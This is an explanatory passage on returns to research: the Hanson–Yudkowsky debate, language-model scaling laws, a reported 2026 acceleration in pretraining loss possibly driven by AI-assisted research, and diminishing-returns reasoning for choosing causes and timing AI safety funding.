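Robin Hanson, an economist who debated the subject with Yudkowsky, gave much more of the credit to culture. People today build on what millions of others worked out, so the gap between humans and chimpanzees overstates what a larger brain achieves by itself. Natural selection also did not get better at designing brains as brains improved. At most, the evolutionary record shows how hard it was to find better brains. It contains no example of minds redesigning themselves, which is the feedback in dispute. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its curve for these returns and check it against history, and he left the shape of the curve open.

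### Scaling laws

Language models provide more direct evidence. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, companies train them to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens in a test text. At a loss of 0.91, the model gives the correct token a typical probability of about 40%, and at 0.76 about 47%.

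Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a language model's loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and model size (the podcast CoRecursive reproduces their plots). Under this law, each equal reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power than the one before. With their exponent for computing power of about 0.05, lowering the loss from 1.00 to 0.95 takes 2.8 times as much computing power, lowering it from 0.90 to 0.85 takes 3.1 times as much, and lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75 takes 3.6 times as much.

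Scaling laws hold the training method fixed, though, and researchers keep improving it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given performance, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found a smaller effect in small-scale tests of methods published from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 1.9-fold a year. Either rate lets progress continue without more hardware, much as better tools can raise a farm's output.

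### The break in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss record. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed loss as a common measure on which AI companies could base safety limits. On the test text, which is OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while recent models are below 0.8 and a newer one is at about 0.76, according to KIberblick.

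The METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times. If computing power grew steadily, a scaling law would predict that the fall in loss slows down.

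Measurement error could account for part of the contrast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it released GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so this change could have hidden some progress in the slow years. The change came too early to produce the drop in 2026.

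If the break is real, AI help with research is an obvious possible explanation. METR investigated Anthropic using internal data and estimated that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3. It attributed most of this speed-up to AI doing research and saw no diminishing returns strong enough to stop a further one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public version of METR's findings omits much of the evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

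In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation for OpenAI's curve. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it solved its training problems, it could apply the accumulated human research and its unused computing power together. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

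The size of the earlier decline supports gw. If the 2020 exponent held for OpenAI's code, which is uncertain, a fall of 0.022 a year from a loss of 0.91 would require effective computing power to grow only 1.6-fold a year. Most estimates of the gain from better methods alone are higher than that, so the slow years look abnormal too. On the same assumption, the new pace corresponds to growth of about 40-fold a year, which a backlog could supply only temporarily.

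Anthropic's data also fit a partial catch-up. On 4 December, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's own loss curve, running from Claude 1 to recent internal models, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because they use different test data. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. A backlog at OpenAI cannot explain a speed-up at Anthropic, so AI help may still have contributed at both companies.

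### Capability without a matching break

The Epoch Capabilities Index and a similar index from METR show no matching break in early 2026. In Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's best models improved at about 15 points a year both from August to December 2025 and from December to March 2026. Only a month of the second period falls after the break, and most scores have margins of error of two or three points, but the rate certainly did not rise sevenfold.

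A different choice of scale cannot explain this, because if the index were simply loss on another smooth scale, both would have to show the same jump. The index must also reflect something that loss misses, probably the effect of training after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which taught models to reason at length before they answer.

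The timing fits as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that three of four measures clearly accelerated when reasoning models arrived in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was barely changing. Those three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically. Scores on the fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, rose at a steady rate throughout. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, so the indices can rise even if loss does not fall.

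An earlier speed-up at OpenAI complicates METR's finding at Anthropic. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's index scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, and Anthropic's could be the same one-off gain from reasoning training, a year later.

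We therefore cannot conclude from the loss data that intelligence now yields rising returns, or from the steady indices that returns are falling. Equal drops in loss may not bring equal gains in ability. Pachocki warns that small improvements could correspond to large leaps in ability near the lowest possible loss, which is unknown. If that minimum were 0.65, for example, a fall from 0.75 to 0.70 would remove half of the remaining avoidable error.

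## Diminishing returns in choosing which causes to support

Effective altruists use diminishing returns to decide which causes to support. If the first money spent on a problem does the most good, donors should look for problems on which other people spend little. This argument is a version of the fishing-out claim, because it assumes that people take the best opportunities first. It differs slightly from the law of diminishing returns, which holds other inputs fixed, because a growing field gains new tools and ideas along with its money.

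### Three factors that multiply

The usual method comes from the funder Coefficient Giving, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours developed it further. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* rates each problem on three factors:

- Scale is the good that solving the problem would do.
- Tractability, or solvability, is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve.
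- Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives, and so how large a percentage increase one extra dollar makes.

*Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the method, writes the three as fractions:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar)

Suppose that a field spends $10 million a year on a problem, that 1% more money would solve 0.1% of the problem, and that solving 1% of it would save 10,000 years of healthy life. Another $100,000 would then save 1,000 years of healthy life, at $100 each. If the field already spent $1 billion a year and the other numbers stayed the same, each year of healthy life would cost $10,000.

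The result depends on the other numbers staying the same. The middle terms of the formula cancel, so the formula is true of any problem, whatever its returns. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a later essay on the method, explains that the formula becomes informative only with a further assumption, such as constant tractability. Under that assumption, each 1% increase in money does the same good however large the field already is, so returns are logarithmic.

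Take two equally important problems, one with $10 million a year and one with $1 billion, and suppose that the good done depends on spending, z, in the same way for both:

| Good done grows with | Good from 1% more money, larger field relative to smaller | Good from the next dollar, smaller field relative to larger |
|---|---|---|
| z² (increasing returns) | 10,000× | 0.01× |
| z (constant returns) | 100× | 1× |
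| √z | 10× | 10× |
| log z | 1× | 100× |

The larger field has 100 times the money in every row. With constant returns, its higher tractability exactly cancels its lower neglectedness, so neglectedness makes no difference. Neglectedness is therefore a reason for a donor to choose a field only if returns diminish, and the strength of that reason depends on how steeply they diminish.

80,000 Hours thinks returns are most likely logarithmic. It notes that the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on tackling factory farming, a ratio of at least 3,000. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar for tackling factory farming has an advantage as large as that ratio. Square-root returns would reduce the advantage to about 55 times.

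### Why returns might be logarithmic

The main theoretical case comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote a series of essays on it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. For some problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, nobody knows even roughly how much work a solution will take. Suppose that a problem yields nothing until total spending reaches some threshold, and that the threshold is as likely to lie between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million, or between $100 million and $1 billion. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is then

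log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x)

where x and y are the lowest and highest plausible thresholds, here $1 million and $1 billion. Every doubling of z adds about 10 percentage points. Going from $10 million to $20 million costs $10 million, while going from $100 million to $200 million costs $100 million for the same gain, so the chance bought by one more dollar is proportional to 1/z.

In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt multiplies this chance by the benefit of a solution, B, to get kB/z. The formula matches the three factors, with B as scale, 1/z as neglectedness and k as tractability, although he had not set out to reproduce them. For example, he assumes that fusion research costs $5 billion a year, success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and the chance of success is 50% by the time total spending has grown 100-fold. Each extra dollar would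 then produce about $22 of benefit.

Cotton-Barratt argues that returns should be roughly logarithmic for a whole field of problems too. If the problems' difficulties vary over several orders of magnitude and are unrelated to their benefits, solving all the problems that cost about $10 million each takes ten times as much money as solving all those that cost about $1 million each, for a similar total benefit. The pattern is weaker if researchers work on everything in parallel. In one of his simulations, with 100 problems each 5% harder than the last, doubling resources from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, instead of the factor of 2 that logarithmic returns would give. He also warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field.

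*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) cites supporting data on drug approvals, research progress and the fall in manufacturing costs with experience. The chip record that Bloom and colleagues studied also fits logarithmic returns if every doubling of chip density is equally valuable, but it shows steeply increasing returns if value is proportional to the number of transistors. Logarithmic returns are therefore a reasonable default for someone who knows little about a field, but the field's own record is a much better guide.

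### Thresholds and fixed costs

Small fields can have increasing returns. If a laboratory needs $5 million of equipment before its first experiment, the first $1 million achieves nothing on its own. A campaign for a new law may achieve nothing until it wins a majority. Groundwork can also reveal the best opportunities, so that later money does more good than earlier money.

Uncertainty about where a threshold lies removes part of this problem. Suppose that winning a campaign takes between $1 million and $1 billion, with the same spread of probabilities as before. Other people will spend $10 million, and a group of donors can add another $10 million. Their donation raises the chance of winning by about 10 percentage points, though they may think everything depends on them if their best guess is that victory costs $15 million. If other people were already spending $100 million, the same donation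 would add only 1.4 points, so expected returns diminish even though the campaign either wins or loses.

This doesn't help when the fixed cost is known, as with the laboratory. A donor then has to judge a grant large enough to cover the equipment instead of the next dollar. 80,000 Hours suspects that increasing returns are more common within organisations than across whole problem areas. It is also reluctant to treat any problem as almost untouched, and assumes that each one receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

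*Against neglectedness* also argues that returns should diminish more slowly on larger problems. Building a robust system of global governance involves far more work than eliminating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, so the easy work should last longer. That is plausible, but the framework can account for it through scale. If one problem contains 100 times as many equally useful tasks as another, solving all of it does 100 times as much good, which makes up for 100 times the spending. If the larger problem takes 100 times the work but solving it does no more good, the smaller problem is the better choice.

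### Is neglect a warning sign?

If every donor gave wherever the next dollar did the most good, the next dollar would do equal good everywhere. A field would then be small because it had few good opportunities. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only if other people neglect a field for bad reasons, such as giving little weight to future generations. It gives ageing as an example of a field neglected for a better reason. Ageing causes almost two thirds of ill health worldwide, but few institutes study how to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists expect that to be very hard.

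*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* replies that tractability varies too little to cancel large differences in neglectedness. Suppose that doubling the resources for a typical problem solves 10% of it. For a problem one tenth as tractable, the same progress takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, and most solvable problems are easier than that. Cotton-Barratt makes a similar point with his formula, which uses only the logarithm of the remaining difficulty, so a problem that may need a million times the work done so far is still a third as tractable as one that may need 100 times.

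However, both replies assume logarithmic returns, and neither helps with a problem that has no solution. For example, research on perpetual motion machines is extremely neglected, but more money would achieve nothing. Neglect is a good reason to investigate a problem, but a donor still needs some evidence that progress is possible.

### Resources still to come

*About the neglectedness of longtermism and future work* objects that comparisons between causes usually count only the resources available in the near term. People may go on working for centuries on a problem that looks neglected today.

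How much this matters depends on whether the problem has a deadline. Without one, an extra dollar mainly brings the solution forward. If a field is spending $100 million a year when researchers solve the problem, an earlier donation of $1 million brings the solution forward by about four days. If the problem must be solved by a certain date, its neglectedness depends on everything people will spend on it before then. A field with $10 million today and $10 billion to come before the deadline is less neglected than one with $100 million today and $1 billion to come.

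### AI safety after its growth

AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, used to be a standard example of a neglected cause. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that total spending in 2017 was about $9 million. The funder Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

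Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main philanthropic funders. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026, with some double counting. The 2026 total includes a rough estimate of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of its AI grants.

On these figures, spending has grown about 200-fold since 2017. If annual spending is a fair stand-in for the total, the next dollar does about 1/200 as much good as it did then under logarithmic returns, and about 1/14 as much under square-root returns. The growth from 2025 to 2026 alone cuts the value of the next dollar to 31% under logarithmic returns and 55% under square-root returns. AI safety still receives about 160 times less than global health, but it now receives at least 18 times 80,000 Hours' figure for factory farming. Neglectedness alone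 no longer makes AI safety stand out, so the case for giving to it has to rest mostly on scale and tractability.

Even these totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to rough estimates of this kind, warns against using a broad version of a problem to measure importance and a narrow one to measure spending. People make this mistake when they count every possible harm from AI under scale but only charitable grants under neglectedness.

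The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly than the money. About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022, though such counts miss many researchers in universities and companies. Hiring continued in 2026. The training organisation BlueDot Impact, for example, grew from 6 people to 20 in six months. Coefficient Giving still sees more promising projects than people to work on them.

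Money and people therefore need separate treatment. In a comment on *Against neglectedness*, a member of the 80,000 Hours team suggested measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of funding times the square root of talent. If the good done grows with the logarithm of effective resources, extra funding makes the next dollar less valuable but doesn't change the value of the next worker. If returns diminish more slowly than that, extra funding makes the next worker more valuable. 80,000 Hours' published rule is to score a field by whichever input makes it look most crowded. For AI safety that input is money, so the rule probably understates what another capable researcher could add.

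Money also hasn't reached every part of the field. The initiative grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for a $1 million round in 2026, according to Manifund. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and the money went to 33 projects.

### Work now or work later?

For AI safety, the relevant deadline is the arrival of AI systems too powerful to correct. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered how the value of work depends on when people do it. Early research may address the wrong risk, or someone may later do it more easily with better tools, a problem he calls nearsightedness. He thought specific research done too early could have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

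Other work, such as choosing a better direction, training people and building a movement, is worth more if it comes early. Ord suggested that an hour of early movement building could produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding people at the last minute cannot make up for the missing years. At the time, surveyed experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. Ord recommended concentrating on growth and direction for the next decade and leaving most of the specific research until later.

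Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that diminishing returns favour preparing for AI that arrives soon, because less work will have gone into safety by then. He compared arrival within 20 years with arrival 20 to 70 years away, using median estimates from colleagues. Early arrival was 0.22 times as likely, but present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the later problem would receive 10 times the resources. Multiplying these three figures makes work on early arrival about 3.3 times as valuable as work on later arrival. Using the lowest individual estimates instead gives 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. A second model, in which work now attracts more work later, slightly favoured the later scenario.

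Both essays are about when AI arrives, but the same reasoning applies to the speed of takeoff. Suppose the world will have spent $10 billion on safety when AI reaches roughly human level, and will spend $5 billion a year after that. The total will be $11.25 billion if the critical moment comes three months later, and $60 billion if it comes ten years later. Under logarithmic returns, a dollar spent today is therefore worth about five times as much in the fast takeoff as in the slow one. A slow takeoff also lets researchers study the dangerous systems themselves, which reduces nearsightedness, so waiting does less harm.

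AI could narrow this gap by doing safety research. Three months of work by many capable AI systems might amount to years of human work, and diminishing returns depend on the amount of useful research done rather than the time it takes. This assumes that people can trust the results and that safety research speeds up as much as the rest of AI research. If safety research lags, a fast takeoff makes early human work even more valuable.

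Coefficient Giving now says that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and that money received today is worth more than money received in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. It also expects new donors. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate that donors could spend $37–100 billion a year across all causes. If much of that reached AI safety before takeoff, each dollar given now would matter less, except where it helped the field use the later money well. If takeoff came first, most of that money would arrive too late to help. Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, argues that the evidence cannot establish when AI will transform the world, and that the field should choose its mix of work with that uncertainty in mind.
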